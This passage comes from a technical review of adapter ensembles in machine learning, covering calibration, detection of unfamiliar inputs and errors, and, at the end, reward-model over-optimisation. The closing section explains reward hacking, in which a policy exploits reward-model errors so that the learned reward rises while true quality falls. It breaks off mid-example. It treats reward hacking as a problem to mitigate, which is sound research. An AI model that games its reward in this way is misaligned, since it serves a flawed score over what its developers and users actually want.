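| Turkoglu: CIFAR-100 | 82.1% | 85.4% | 88.2% | 0.062 | 0.039 | 0.011 |
| Turkoglu: textures | 60.2% | 65.4% | 78.4% | 0.116 | 0.076 | 0.066 |
| Turkoglu: pets | 81.4% | 89.2% | 86.1% | 0.086 | 0.133 | 0.090 |
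| Gabetni: CIFAR-100 | 92.2% | 93.5% | 92.1% | 0.007 | 0.01 | 0.007 |
| Gabetni: ImageNet | 80.7% | 82.2% | 80.7% | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Suteu and Şerban: CIFAR-100 | 92.8% | 93.1% | 92.1% | 0.042 | 0.029 | 0.079 |
| Suteu and Şerban: ImageNet | 82.1% | 83.7% | 83.3% | 0.041 | 0.013 | 0.061 |

In Turkoglu and colleagues' results, adapters were more accurate in three of four cases, but the ECE results were mixed. Their texture results also suggest that the full fine-tuning baseline was weak. A single network that trained only the strengths in its weight matrices reached 78.4%, the same as the adapter ensemble and 18 points above full fine-tuning of the same model. Full fine-tuning had evidently damaged useful pretrained features or not run long enough.

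In Gabetni and colleagues' tests, the adapter ensemble scored almost exactly the same as a single network, as we would expect if its members hardly differed. The single network was already well calibrated, so its ECE could fall only slightly. Its predictions could still improve, since the full ensemble lowered NLL on ImageNet from 0.71 to 0.65, while the adapter ensemble left it at 0.71. The full ensemble's members were pretrained separately, which makes it a stronger baseline than the one Mühlematter and colleagues used.

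Suteu and Şerban's study is the closer replication because they started all members from one pretrained model. Their adapter ensemble was worse calibrated than even a single network. On CIFAR-100, the ensemble seems underconfident. If it were overconfident throughout, its accuracy and ECE would imply an average confidence of 99.96% and a Brier score near 0.158, but its Brier score was 0.128. A temperature below 1 would probably correct much of the calibration error.

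On ImageNet, the adapter ensembles' ECE had a mean of 0.061 and a standard deviation of 0.092 over three runs. With a standard deviation larger than the mean, one run must have been far worse than the others, for example with two runs at 0.008 and one at 0.168. Two of the three adapter ensembles may therefore have been better calibrated than the full ensemble.

The training recipe could explain the bad run. Suteu and Şerban used the same recipe for all methods, without tuning it for adapters, and it combined stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with a large initial A. Under plain gradient descent, an adapter's first correction scales with the square of A, so making A ten times larger makes the correction 100 times larger. With an Adam-type optimiser, it would be only about ten times larger. Mühlematter and colleagues used SGD only on iNaturalist, where they kept A at its usual scale.

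## How does the number of members change calibration?

The adapter ensembles described so far have three to 20 members. Each added member lowers the expected NLL of the pooled prediction by less than the one before, but it can raise the ECE.

### Why the gains shrink

Take one question. Let pₛ be the probability that member s gives to the right answer, and p̄ the average over all S members. If the members' predictions are similar, a second-order expansion gives

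−log pₛ ≈ −log p̄ − (pₛ − p̄)/p̄ + (pₛ − p̄)²/(2p̄²)

Averaging over the members removes the middle term, because deviations from an average sum to zero. The difference between the average member's loss and the pool's loss, which is the spread, is then

spread ≈ V/(2p̄²), where V = (1/S) Σₛ (pₛ − p̄)²

V measures variation around the members' own average. Let σ² be the variance of pₛ over all possible seeds. The average p̄ has a variance of σ²/S, so the expected value of V is σ² − σ²/S, and

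spread with S members ≈ (1 − 1/S) × spread with unlimited members

Two members therefore give 50% of the possible gain, which is as much as all later members add together. Five members give 80%, ten give 90% and twenty give 95%.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues correct for ensemble size by applying the inverse of this factor, so the factor and the correction both assume independent draws from one population. Adapters that differ only in their seeds meet this assumption if we treat the pretrained model and the training data as fixed. Errors that all members share because of the model or the data then contribute nothing to σ², and adding members does not remove them.

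The law is exact for the Brier score, because the gain from averaging equals the variance of the members' predictions. The law can be checked on real adapters using results from Mühlematter and colleagues, who trained ensembles of eight and of 16 rank-4 adapters on HAM10000, a dataset of skin lesion photographs.

| Adapters | Accuracy | ECE | NLL | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.2% | 0.085 | 0.569 | 0.256 |
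| 8 | 88.0% | 0.036 | 0.347 | 0.179 |
| 16 | 88.0% | 0.037 | 0.342 | 0.175 |

Averaging eight adapters lowered the Brier score by 0.077, assuming the single adapter is typical of the members. Under the law, that should be 7/8 of the possible gain, so 16 adapters should score about 0.174. The measured score was 0.175.

The same calculation for NLL predicts 0.331, but the measured value was 0.342. The approximation is worse here because some members' predictions are far apart. Suppose each member is equally likely to assign the right answer a probability of 0.99 or 0.01. Two members still get 50% of the possible gain in NLL, but five get 89% instead of the predicted 80%, since one member that is right is enough to prevent the largest losses. On questions like these, later members add even less than the law predicts.

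### Why averaging can make calibration worse

A pool of S members is the average of the S smaller pools that each leave out one member. NLL is convex, so the full pool's loss is at most the average loss of these smaller pools. Adding another member from the same population therefore never raises the expected NLL. The same argument applies to the Brier score but not to ECE, which depends on the gap between confidence and accuracy.

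The pool's confidence is the largest of its averaged probabilities, and this can't exceed the members' average confidence:

max_y (1/S) Σₛ pₛ(y) ≤ (1/S) Σₛ max_y pₛ(y)

The two sides are equal only if all members share a top answer. Any disagreement about the top answer lowers the pool's confidence, while averaging usually raises its accuracy. Both changes improve calibration if the members are overconfident. If the members are calibrated, the pool becomes underconfident, and if they are underconfident, the pool becomes more so. Mühlematter and colleagues credit Rahaman and Thiery (2020) with observing that accuracy grows faster than confidence when underconfident models are combined.

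A hypothetical ensemble of three members shows how large the effect can be. The members answer questions with two possible answers, each is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. All three agree on 52% of the questions, and they are right on 98% of those. On the rest, two members outvote the third, and the majority is right 80% of the time. The ensemble's overall accuracy is 89.6% regardless of how confident its members are, but its calibration depends on their confidence.

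| Each member's confidence | Member's ECE | Pool's confidence | Pool's ECE | Member's NLL | Pool's NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0 | 70.4% | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| 95% | 0.15 | 80.6% | 0.09 | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| 99% | 0.19 | 83.3% | 0.07 | 0.93 | 0.30 |

In the first row, averaging perfectly calibrated members raises ECE from 0 to 0.19 even though it improves NLL. In the other two rows, the members are overconfident, and averaging them makes the ensemble mildly underconfident. Real adapters share many of their errors, so averaging raises accuracy less and lowers confidence less. If they shared all their errors, averaging would change neither.

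### Experiments with different numbers of adapters

The CIFAR-100 results of Mühlematter and colleagues resemble the first row of the invented example. Going from one adapter to 16 raised accuracy from 79.6% to 82.5% but barely changed average confidence, so ECE rose from 0.014 to 0.035. NLL and the Brier score still improved.

The temperatures that gave the lowest ECE show the same shift. The best temperature fell from 1.0 for one adapter to 0.8 for 16, and from 2.0 for one fully fine-tuned network to 1.6 for 16. Both drops are about a fifth, but the tests used steps of 0.2, so the match may be a coincidence. The fully fine-tuned networks started out so overconfident that the lower confidence from averaging improved their calibration, whereas the adapters were not overconfident to begin with.

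On HAM10000, where single adapters are overconfident, ECE fell as the ensemble grew. Nearly all of the improvement came with the first eight members. Doubling the ensemble to 16 did not change accuracy and moved ECE by at most 0.001.

Wang and colleagues averaged the results of five random groups of each size, drawn from their 20 LLaMA-13b adapters. Accuracy, NLL and ECE all improved as the groups grew, with smaller gains at larger sizes. This fits the argument about confidence, because their adapters were already overconfident. But there is less evidence for the large-group results than for the small-group ones, because any two groups of 15 share at least ten adapters and there is only one possible group of 20.

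Adding more members won't fix severe overconfidence in the individual members. In the benchmark by Samplawski and colleagues, with 640 Winogrande examples, ten adapters lowered the NLL from 2.614 to 1.803. If that drop is 90% of the possible gain, an unlimited number of adapters would lower the NLL to roughly 1.71, still far worse than a coin flip or a single adapter with temperature scaling.

The (1 − 1/S) law is also a poor guide for snapshots like those of Farag and colleagues, because later snapshots may have overfitted more than earlier ones. Adding a snapshot also requires a longer run or shorter training cycles, which may change the other members, whereas adding an adapter from a separate run leaves the existing ones unchanged.

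### Sixteen small adapters or one large one

Another way to use more trainable weights is to raise the rank of a single adapter. A rank-128 adapter has as many weights as 16 rank-8 adapters, but on CIFAR-100 it did worse than even one of them. Its NLL was 0.867, compared with 0.671 for one rank-8 adapter and 0.587 for an ensemble of 16.

The large adapter could represent the average of the 16 small corrections exactly, because a sum of 16 rank-8 matrices has rank at most 128. But averaging weights isn't the same as averaging predictions, since the attention layers and the softmax are nonlinear. The large adapter can also use all its weights together to fit the training images, which probably explains its higher ECE. Each small adapter has to fit the same images with a sixteenth of those weights, and the predictions are averaged only after training.

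### Recalibrating an ensemble

If averaging leaves the predictions underconfident or overconfident, the user can correct them with a temperature fitted on held-out questions. The temperature can come after pooling or before it. Heiss and colleagues call these "pool-then-calibrate" and "calibrate-then-pool". If zₛ is the vector of logits from member s and p̄ is now the whole pooled distribution, the two corrected predictions are

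pool-then-calibrate: softmax(log p̄ / T)

calibrate-then-pool: (1/S) Σₛ softmax(zₛ / T)

The order of pooling and temperature scaling matters when members disagree. For example, the two members of one pair might assign probabilities of 0.99 and 0.50 to option a, while both members of another pair assign it 0.745. Both pairs have a pooled probability of 0.745, and applying a temperature of 0.5 after pooling raises it to 0.895. Applying the same temperature before pooling still brings the pair that agrees to 0.895, but brings the pair that disagrees to only 0.750, because the confident member was already close to 1 and the member at 0.50 stays there at any temperature.

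Applying a temperature T to each member before pooling can change which answer ranks first, which applying it after pooling cannot do. As T approaches zero, each member's probability concentrates on its top answer, and the pool becomes a majority vote. When T is very large, the pool ranks answers by their average logit, as geometric pooling does.

According to Heiss and colleagues, a single temperature is often not enough because an ensemble can have too much of one kind of uncertainty and too little of the other. In their illustration, the members are slightly underconfident near the training data, where they agree, and overconfident far from it, where they disagree too little. Raising the temperature corrects the second problem but makes the first one worse. Their method, JUCAL (joint uncertainty calibration), therefore fits two numbers. With z̄ as the average of the members' logits, the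 corrected prediction is

(1/S) Σₛ softmax([(1 − c₂) z̄ + c₂ zₛ] / c₁)

The first number, c₁, is an ordinary temperature applied to each member. The second, c₂, moves every member's logits away from the average if above 1 and towards it if below 1. JUCAL searches a grid of values for both and keeps the pair with the lowest NLL on held-out data. It needs only the members' outputs, not their weights.

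With c₁ = 1, the two pairs of members from the last example give option a these probabilities:

| c₂ | Members at 0.99 and 0.50 | Both members at 0.745 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.909 | 0.745 |
| 1 | 0.745 | 0.745 |
| 2 | 0.545 | 0.745 |

Setting c₂ to 0 gives geometric pooling, and setting it to 1 gives calibrate-then-pool. Higher values of c₂ lower the pool's confidence where the members disagree and don't change it where they agree. In the illustration, JUCAL can combine a c₁ below 1 with a c₂ well above 1, which raises confidence near the training data and lowers it elsewhere.

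Heiss and colleagues tested JUCAL on six text classification tasks, using stored predictions from many fine-tuned language models. Compared with the best existing calibration methods, it lowered NLL by up to 15% and shrank prediction sets by up to 20%. A prediction set is a list of answers meant to include the right one with a chosen frequency, so a smaller set is more informative. In some cases, five members with JUCAL did better than ensembles of up to 50 with an ordinary temperature. These are the largest improvements rather than typical ones, but they suggest that adding a second calibration number can help more than adding many members.

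The benefit for adapter ensembles is less certain. JUCAL multiplies existing disagreement, so it can't help on a question where all the adapters make the same mistake. If the adapters hardly disagree anywhere, the best c₂ may be very large and will then magnify random differences between members along with informative ones. A small calibration set increases this risk because it may contain only a few questions on which the members disagree.

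### What each member costs

Storage is the smallest added requirement of another member. Mühlematter and colleagues found that 16 adapters and their shared model have 1.12 times as many weights as a single network, or about a fourteenth as many as 16 full networks. They also need about a ninth as much memory as the full networks to classify an image. Twenty adapters of the size that Wang and colleagues used on LLaMA-13b would add 0.6 GB to the shared model, while 20 full copies would take up 500 GB.

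Computation grows much faster than storage with the number of members. All members receive the same input, so they could share the multiplication by W₀ in the first adapted layer. After that layer, each member has a different x that the frozen matrices must process separately, so every member needs almost a full forward pass of its own. When the members generate text, each one also needs its own stored results for the words so far, so memory use grows with document length.

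The measured times can understate how much computation extra members require. Sixteen adapters took 14.8 milliseconds to classify one image, only 2.8 times as long as a single full network. One small image leaves most of a graphics processor idle, and the software used the spare capacity to run the members in parallel. On a processor that is already busy, 16 members would take close to 16 times as long as one. The 16 full networks took more than five times as long as the 16 adapters, partly because a technical problem prevented the software from running them in parallel.

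Training adapters can take more memory than training full networks. Mühlematter and colleagues used about 16 GB at peak to train all 16 adapters together, but about 2 GB to train full networks one at a time. Training the adapters one at a time would avoid the extra memory and let the user stop as soon as another member no longer helps.

### Choosing the number

The law can help decide when to stop adding members. If G is the spread with unlimited members, the NLL of a pool of S members is about G/S above its limit. Two adapters are enough for a first estimate of G, which is about twice their spread on held-out questions. Suppose two adapters have an average NLL of 0.60 and their pool has an NLL of 0.55. The spread is 0.05 and G is about 0.10, so unlimited members would reach about 0.50. Getting within 0.01 of that takes about ten members, and getting within 0.02 takes about five.

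Raw ECE is a bad basis for choosing between a single adapter and an ensemble. On CIFAR-100, it would have led to choosing a single adapter, although the ensemble had better predictions and a temperature of 0.8 removed about half of the ensemble's calibration error. It is better to fit one temperature to a single adapter and another to the pool of two, then compare their NLLs on questions used for neither training nor fitting. Doubling the difference roughly estimates how much unlimited members could add. If that gain is too small to matter, one adapter with a fitted temperature is the better choice.

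A larger model may be a better use of the compute than a larger ensemble. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured ensembles of several sizes of Pythia, a family of public language models all trained on the same amount of text. Single models with 162 million weights had an average loss of 0.658 nats per byte, and pooling nine of them lowered it to 0.627. A single model with 405 million weights had an average loss of 0.588 and needs less than a third of the compute of the nine. The estimated limit for pooling the smaller models is 0.623, so adding more of them would not have matched the larger model.

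Ravanbakhsh and colleagues studied separately pretrained models, which gain more from averaging than models with a shared history. They predict that, at very large sizes, ensembles will outperform a larger model with the same budget, because spread shrinks more slowly than the remaining reducible loss as models grow. At the sizes they measured, most ensembles still did worse.

Five members are a reasonable starting point if only the pooled prediction matters, because going from five to ten doubles the compute and adds only 10% of the possible gain. Using disagreement to flag individual questions may require more. If the members' predictions on a question are normally distributed, the variance estimated from S members has a relative standard error of √(2/(S − 1)), which is 71% for five members, 47% for ten and 32% for twenty. With five members, two questions with the same true level of disagreement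 can easily get scores that differ by a factor of two or more.

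## Does disagreement reveal errors on unfamiliar inputs?

Deployed models often receive inputs that differ from their training data (distribution shift). A skin lesion classifier may get photographs from a new camera, or a model trained on science questions may get one about law. Ensembles look well suited to this problem because training leads their members to agree on familiar inputs but constrains them much less on unfamiliar ones.

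Reliability under distribution shift covers three tasks. Calibration requires that confidence still match accuracy on the new inputs. Out-of-distribution detection requires an uncertainty score that is higher for unfamiliar inputs than for familiar ones, and error detection requires one that is higher for wrong answers than for right ones. A model can do well at one of these tasks and badly at another. For example, if it answers unfamiliar questions correctly, high confidence is appropriate but doesn't help detect that the questions are unfamiliar.

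Papers usually measure both kinds of detection by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For error detection, AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right answer, counting ties as half. Suppose two wrong answers score 0.6 and 0.2, and two right answers score 0.3 and 0.1. The wrong answer scores higher in three of the four wrong-right pairs, so the AUROC is 75 on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect.

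AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. In a choice between two answers, temperature scaling changes the confidences but not their order, so it can correct calibration without making errors easier to find. An ensemble could therefore improve error detection in a way that temperature scaling can't.

### Unfamiliar and corrupted images

The most favourable results for adapters come from Mühlematter and colleagues. They trained two 16-member ensembles of classifiers on CIFAR-100. They then tested how well the probability of the top class separated CIFAR-100 images from those in CIFAR-10, which has similar photographs of other classes, and SVHN, which has photographs of house numbers.

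| Method | AUROC, CIFAR-10 | AUROC, SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| Single network, all weights trained | 75.6 | 76.4 |
| Single adapter | 80.0 | 85.9 |
| Full fine-tuning ensemble | 79.0 | 74.8 |
| Adapter ensemble | 82.1 | 89.9 |

The adapter ensemble did best on both sets and beat the full fine-tuning ensemble by 15 points on house numbers. Most of that lead comes from using adapters rather than from averaging them. On both sets, a single adapter detected unfamiliar images better than 16 fully fine-tuned networks did. On house numbers, averaging raised the adapters' score by 4.0 points and lowered the full networks' score by 1.6.

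The experiment doesn't test disagreement directly either. The pooled probability of the top class falls when members disagree about it, but also when they are all unsure. The 4-point gain could come from disagreement, better predictions from averaging, or both.

An AUROC of 89.9 still allows many mistakes. A threshold that puts 95% of one set on the correct side puts 42% of the other on the wrong side for house numbers, and 54% for CIFAR-10.

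Mühlematter and colleagues also tested calibration on corrupted CIFAR images, using 19 types of corruption at five severity levels. The classifiers had trained on clean images, with rotation as the only augmentation. The adapter ensemble outperformed the other methods and kept its ECE relatively low even when the corruption was severe. On CIFAR-100, the ensemble's underconfidence on clean images may have helped, because an underconfident model can at first become better calibrated when corruption lowers its accuracy, even if its confidence stays the same.

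### Language models on new subjects

Wang and colleagues trained adapters on CommonsenseQA and tested them on MMLU questions. They also trained adapters on one part of MMLU and tested them on questions from other parts. Averaging five LLaMA-13b adapters improved NLL and ECE on the new questions. Even when averaged, the adapters trained on CommonsenseQA lost some of the pretrained model's ability to answer MMLU questions.

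The detection results were much worse. In two of the settings, every method had an AUROC around or below 50 when using confidence in the top answer to detect unfamiliar questions. Accuracy on those questions rose during fine-tuning, so Wang and colleagues suspect that a model can't detect unfamiliar questions if what it has learned also applies to them.

A low AUROC here is not necessarily a fault. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model is 90% confident on half of the familiar questions, 50% confident on the other half, and 90% confident on every unfamiliar question. If we pair each unfamiliar question with each familiar one, the model is never less confident on the unfamiliar question, and the two are equal in half of the pairs, so the AUROC is 25. To raise it, the model would have to become less confident in answers that are right 90% of the time.

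Samplawski and colleagues have a related objection to testing on new sets of exam questions. They argue that the results depend mostly on what the model learned in pretraining, so they reveal little about fine-tuning. Their benchmark therefore includes other kinds of shift. In one test, the model learns to work out the output of logic circuits drawn as diagrams and is then tested on the same problems written as formulas, or the reverse. With every uncertainty method, models trained on diagrams handled formulas well, but models trained on formulas did not handle diagrams well.

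In another test, they added increasing amounts of random noise to medical scans from SLAKE. At the highest noise level, a single adapter's predictions still had low entropy on the questions it got wrong. The entropy was much higher with the Bayesian methods that use one adapter (BLoB, ScalaBL, TFB and Laplace-LoRA), and temperature scaling was competitive with them. But detecting errors also requires lower entropy on right answers, and a high temperature raises the entropy of right and wrong answers alike.

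In the active learning test, ScalaBL did especially well and TFB did well, but BLoB only about matched dropout. BLoB had been among the best-calibrated methods on familiar questions, so calibration on those questions is a poor predictor of how useful a method's disagreement will be for choosing training examples.

Disagreement between separately pretrained language models tends to rise on unusual text. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found more disagreement on music notation, chemical formulas, chess games and computer-checked proofs than on ordinary web text. Disagreement fell with model size on all these kinds of text across the four sizes they tested, all from one model family.

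### Errors in written answers

*The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* and *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* both used five adapters to look for wrong answers, with very different results.

*The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* took one answer from each adapter and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. It compared this score with two single-model scores, which measure how much the answers vary across repeated samples and across rewordings of the question. TriviaQA contains trivia questions, and GSM8K contains school math problems.

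| Dataset and model | AUROC, five adapters | AUROC, repeated sampling | AUROC, rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, Llama 3 8B | 49.9 | 73.1 | 70.5 |
| TriviaQA, Gemma 3 27B | 49.8 | 63.6 | 76.1 |
| GSM8K, Llama 3 8B | 59.8 | 53.3 | 51.8 |
| GSM8K, Gemma 3 27B | 50.0 | 38.3 | 33.4 |

On trivia, disagreement between the adapters was no better than chance at detecting errors, while both single-model scores worked fairly well. The math results are harder to interpret. The paper gives two rules for deciding whether an answer is correct, word overlap and logical equivalence, and word overlap would be a poor way to mark a math solution. Scores far below 50 also suggest that something besides uncertainty affected the results.

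The adapters may simply have given the same answers. They trained for one pass at a learning rate of 0.00002, and differed only in their seeds. If all five agree on most questions, most scores are zero and the AUROC stays close to 50. More precisely, if the adapters disagree on a share q of the questions they get wrong, the AUROC can be at most

50 + 50q

If the adapters disagree on 10% of the questions they get wrong, the AUROC of disagreement can be at most 55. It reaches 55 only if they never disagree on questions they get right.

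*Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* used much more varied adapters. They had different ranks, adapted different matrices, and were trained on different resamples of the data with learning rates from 0.0001 to 0.0005. The paper used the adapters' probabilities as well as their answers. It tested the detection of both errors and corrupted inputs, in which the passage, supporting fact or question had been swapped for another.

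The table gives AUROC for Gemma-2-9B using either the entropy of the pooled prediction or mutual information, the part of that entropy that comes from disagreement. CoQA has questions about a passage, asked as part of a conversation.

| Dataset | Errors, entropy | Errors, mutual information | Corrupted inputs, entropy | Corrupted inputs, mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 80.6 | 72.3 | 83.0 | 85.4 |
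| TriviaQA with passage | 84.7 | 78.7 | 68.3 | 72.3 |
| TriviaQA without passage | 77.7 | 70.6 | 69.3 | 69.9 |
| OpenBookQA | 94.4 | 94.1 | 76.6 | 76.7 |
| ARC-Challenge | 83.4 | 81.5 | 74.2 | 70.2 |

Entropy was better than mutual information at finding errors on all five datasets, by 6 to 8 points on the three with written answers. This agrees with Malinin and Gales's earlier results on translation and speech. Mutual information was better at finding corrupted inputs on four of the five, though by less than a point on two of those. Many errors occur on questions where all the adapters are unsure, and this shared uncertainty raises entropy but not mutual information. A swapped passage, however, seems to make the adapters give different answers, which raises mutual information.

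On trivia questions without a passage, mutual information scored 70.6, compared with about 50 for the adapters in *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs*. The two papers used different models, training and scores, so we can't tell which difference matters most. Still, the comparison shows that five adapters can give a useful warning of errors on this kind of question.

Laplace-LoRA, a Bayesian baseline that uses only one trained adapter, detected errors slightly better than the pooled entropy of five adapters on the three written-answer datasets (by 0.3 to 1.6 points) and slightly worse on the two multiple-choice ones (by 2.0 to 2.9 points). These comparisons are approximate because each method was tested on its own model's errors. Separate adapters had their largest advantage in detecting corrupted inputs. Laplace-LoRA matched the ensemble there when the corruption replaced a passage, but was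 9 to 21 points behind on the other three datasets.

The paper's own score is one minus the lowest probability that any adapter gives to the chosen answer. If all five adapters give it 0.9, the score is 0.1. If four give it 0.95 and one gives it 0.5, the average is still 0.86, but the score is 0.5. The score therefore rises both when all the adapters give the answer a lower probability and when they disagree. It detected corrupted inputs better than entropy or mutual information on all five datasets tested with Gemma, and reached 88.2 on TriviaQA with a passage. With Qwen2.5-7B, however, mutual information detected them better.

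The same probabilities give a rule for when to answer that needs no threshold. The model commits to an answer only if every adapter gives it a higher probability than any adapter gives any other answer. On CoQA, Gemma committed on 47.6% of questions with the right passage and on 3.6% with the wrong one. Not all of that drop comes from disagreement, because the rule also counts the probability of answers that the search never wrote out, and the wrong passage spreads probability over many such answers.

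### Errors that all members share

Disagreement can't reveal a mistake that all members make with the same confidence, and adapters are prone to such mistakes because they share a pretrained model. If five adapters all give the same wrong answer on 80% of the questions they get wrong, a score that only compares their answers can reach an AUROC of at most 60. Comparing probabilities may do better, because adapters that give the same answer can still differ in confidence. But this helps only if their confidence differs more on wrong answers than on right ones.

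Members can also agree strongly on inputs that are unlike anything in their fine-tuning data. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* tested adapters trained on CoQA with harmful requests. Gemma's adapters committed to an answer, usually a refusal, on 97% of harmful requests, compared with 38% of ordinary instructions, probably because the pretrained model had already learned to refuse. The refusals are appropriate, but low disagreement doesn't mean that an input resembles the fine-tuning data, since the members may have inherited the same response.

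### Does disagreement shrink as models grow?

Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, argues that disagreement can disappear as models grow, and calls this epistemic uncertainty collapse. The argument starts with ensembles whose members are themselves ensembles. Suppose we divide many trained networks into groups of M and average the predictions within each group:

p̄ᵢ(y) = (1/M) Σⱼ pᵢⱼ(y)

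where pᵢⱼ is the prediction of network j in group i. As M grows, every group's average approaches the average over all possible seeds, so the groups end up making the same prediction. The variance between groups falls as 1/M, and for similar predictions so does mutual information. Groups of eight therefore disagree about an eighth as much as single networks do.

The disagreement hasn't disappeared from the networks themselves. Mutual information splits exactly into two parts:

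disagreement among all networks = disagreement between groups + average disagreement within groups

As the groups grow, disagreement moves from the first part to the second. A user who compares only the group averages will miss it.

Kirsch tested this with 24 image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. He divided them into groups, averaged the predictions within each group, and compared the averages. As the groups grew, mutual information on images of house numbers fell sharply, but the AUROC for detecting those images fell only slowly. Some of the drop in AUROC may be noise, because dividing 24 networks into groups of eight leaves only three averages to compare.

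Kirsch suggests that a single wide network may work like an ensemble, because its layers average over many units. An ensemble of wide networks would be an ensemble of ensembles, and its members would disagree less. In small networks trained on handwritten digits, mutual information fell as the networks became wider, while accuracy stayed about the same. Kirsch also found that splitting a large network into smaller parts could recover some disagreement. But these results don't prove that the averaging happens inside the network, and Kirsch notes that other explanations are possible.

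Less disagreement doesn't always make detection worse. In the same digit experiments, AUROC for detecting images of clothing improved slightly as the networks widened. This was possible because AUROC depends on the order of the scores rather than their size. The collapse matters more to users who rely on the size of the disagreement, such as those who apply a small model's threshold to a large one.

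Disagreement can also be low for reasons unrelated to size, even when members are trained independently. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy, 2026) studied networks that make predictions about molecules, roads and other graphs by passing information between neighbouring points. The ensemble members had different random starts but converged to very similar predictions. In classification, averaging five of them raised the likelihood of the right labels by less than 1%, compared with about 20% in earlier work on images. The gains were just as small under distribution shift. Vieira and colleagues link the similar predictions to how these networks smooth over differences between neighbours.

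### Visible and invisible error

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues accept that disagreement shrinks as language models grow, but argue that the remaining error shrinks faster. They call the spread the visible part of the reducible loss, and the rest invisible. Both fall roughly as powers of model size N:

visible loss ∝ N^(−γ), invisible loss ∝ N^(−α)

If α is larger than γ, the visible part's share of the total grows. The fitted exponents imply the following changes when models become ten times larger.

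| Model family | Fall in visible loss | Fall in invisible loss | Change in visible-to-invisible ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DataDecide, trained on C4 | 31% | 42% | × 1.20 |
| DataDecide, trained on Dolma | 30% | 45% | × 1.27 |
| Delphi | 37% | 53% | × 1.34 |
| Qwen | 24% | 47% | × 1.44 |
| Small byte-level models | 17% | 32% | × 1.22 |

In 2025, Rosso and colleagues reported that uncertainty in vision models follows power laws as models and datasets grow. According to Ravanbakhsh and colleagues, such measurements capture only the part of the uncertainty that is visible as disagreement, so a fall in disagreement doesn't show that the total uncertainty has fallen equally fast.

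The argument depends on an estimate of the irreducible loss, or loss floor, which nobody can measure directly. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues put it at 0.317 nats per byte of text, with a range of 0.260 to 0.334. To illustrate why the estimate matters with invented numbers, suppose a larger model lowers the average member's loss from 0.70 to 0.55 and the spread from 0.030 to 0.022.

| Assumed loss floor | Visible share, smaller model | Visible share, larger model |
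|---|---|---|
| 0.334 | 8.2% | 10.2% |
| 0.317 | 7.8% | 9.4% |
| 0.260 | 6.8% | 7.6% |
| 0 | 4.3% | 4.0% |

The visible share rises throughout the estimated range, but less steeply if the floor is lower. In this example, it would stop rising if the floor were below about 0.14. The direction of the trend is therefore more certain than its size.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also used a method that doesn't need the floor. They treated a reference model's predictions as the truth and measured how far each smaller model's predictions were from them. The visible share again tended to rise with size. However, this method doesn't count mistakes that the reference model shares with the smaller ones.

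Even if the trend is right, it gives limited support to adapter ensembles. Most of the ensembles behind it consist of models from separate training runs. Adapters share a pretrained model, so many errors that would differ between separately trained models are common to all the adapters, and disagreement doesn't reveal them. Disagreement can also reveal a larger share of the error without increasing in absolute terms, and an average over a large body of text doesn't show that disagreement is highest on the wrong answers.

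### Could one larger model do the same?

Abe and colleagues argued in 2022 that a single larger network can provide the benefits usually credited to ensembles. In their experiments with image classifiers, ensemble members disagreed most on the images where a larger network improved most on a small one. Disagreement itself did not meaningfully improve uncertainty estimates on unfamiliar images. Ensembles also performed about as well under distribution shift as their results on familiar images predicted, so they had no robustness beyond what came from being better models.

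The adapter results partly fit this argument. On unfamiliar images, most of the gain came from better individual members. Entropy, which a single model can also provide, was better than disagreement for detecting errors. The strongest evidence against the argument comes from tests on detecting corrupted inputs. Five adapters did much better than Laplace-LoRA on three datasets, and mutual information sometimes improved detection beyond entropy alone. But that comparison used models of the same size, so a larger model might have closed the gap.

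A user whose hardware can't hold a larger model can also estimate uncertainty without an adapter ensemble, by sampling repeated answers or rewording the question. These methods require several passes through the model but no extra training, and they detected errors on trivia questions where five lightly trained adapters did not.

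## Do adapter ensembles make reward models safer to optimise against?

Developers use a reward model's scores to train another model or select its outputs, and both processes favour outputs whose scores are too high. These conditions are harder than ordinary question answering, where users usually aren't looking for the model's mistakes. Adapter ensembles can reduce the damage, mainly if the developer lowers the reward where members disagree, but they can't correct errors that all members share.

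### Reward models and over-optimisation

A reward model takes a prompt x and a response y and returns a single score, r(x, y). It is usually a language model whose output layer has been replaced by one that produces one number. The training data are pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a label for the one that people preferred. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that people prefer y to y′ is

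p(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ)

A score difference of 1 corresponds to a predicted probability of 73% that a person prefers the higher-scoring response, and a difference of 2 corresponds to 88%. The training loss is the negative log-likelihood of people's choices.

Developers use the scores in two main ways. Best-of-n sampling generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. Reinforcement learning changes the weights of the language model, called the policy, to raise its expected reward. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward, equal to λ times the policy's KL divergence from the original model, to keep the policy close to that model.

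*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) describes how the learned reward tends to keep rising while true quality rises only for a while and then often falls. This is called over-optimisation, or reward hacking.

The best possible policy, as in the *POETS* setting, gives each response a probability proportional to π₀(y) exp[r(y)/λ], where π₀ is the original model. If the reward model overrates a response by e, the response's weight is too large by a factor of exp(e/λ). An error of 1 multiplies the weight by 2.7 at λ = 1 and by about 22,000 at λ = 0.1. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) derive the resulting loss of true reward, which depends on this exponential factor.

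Suppose a model gives three kinds of response. Ordinary responses have a true reward of 0, and good ones, which make up 10% of the total, have a true reward of 1. The reward model scores both correctly. One response in a thousand is flawed and has a true reward of −2, but the reward model gives it a score of 3.

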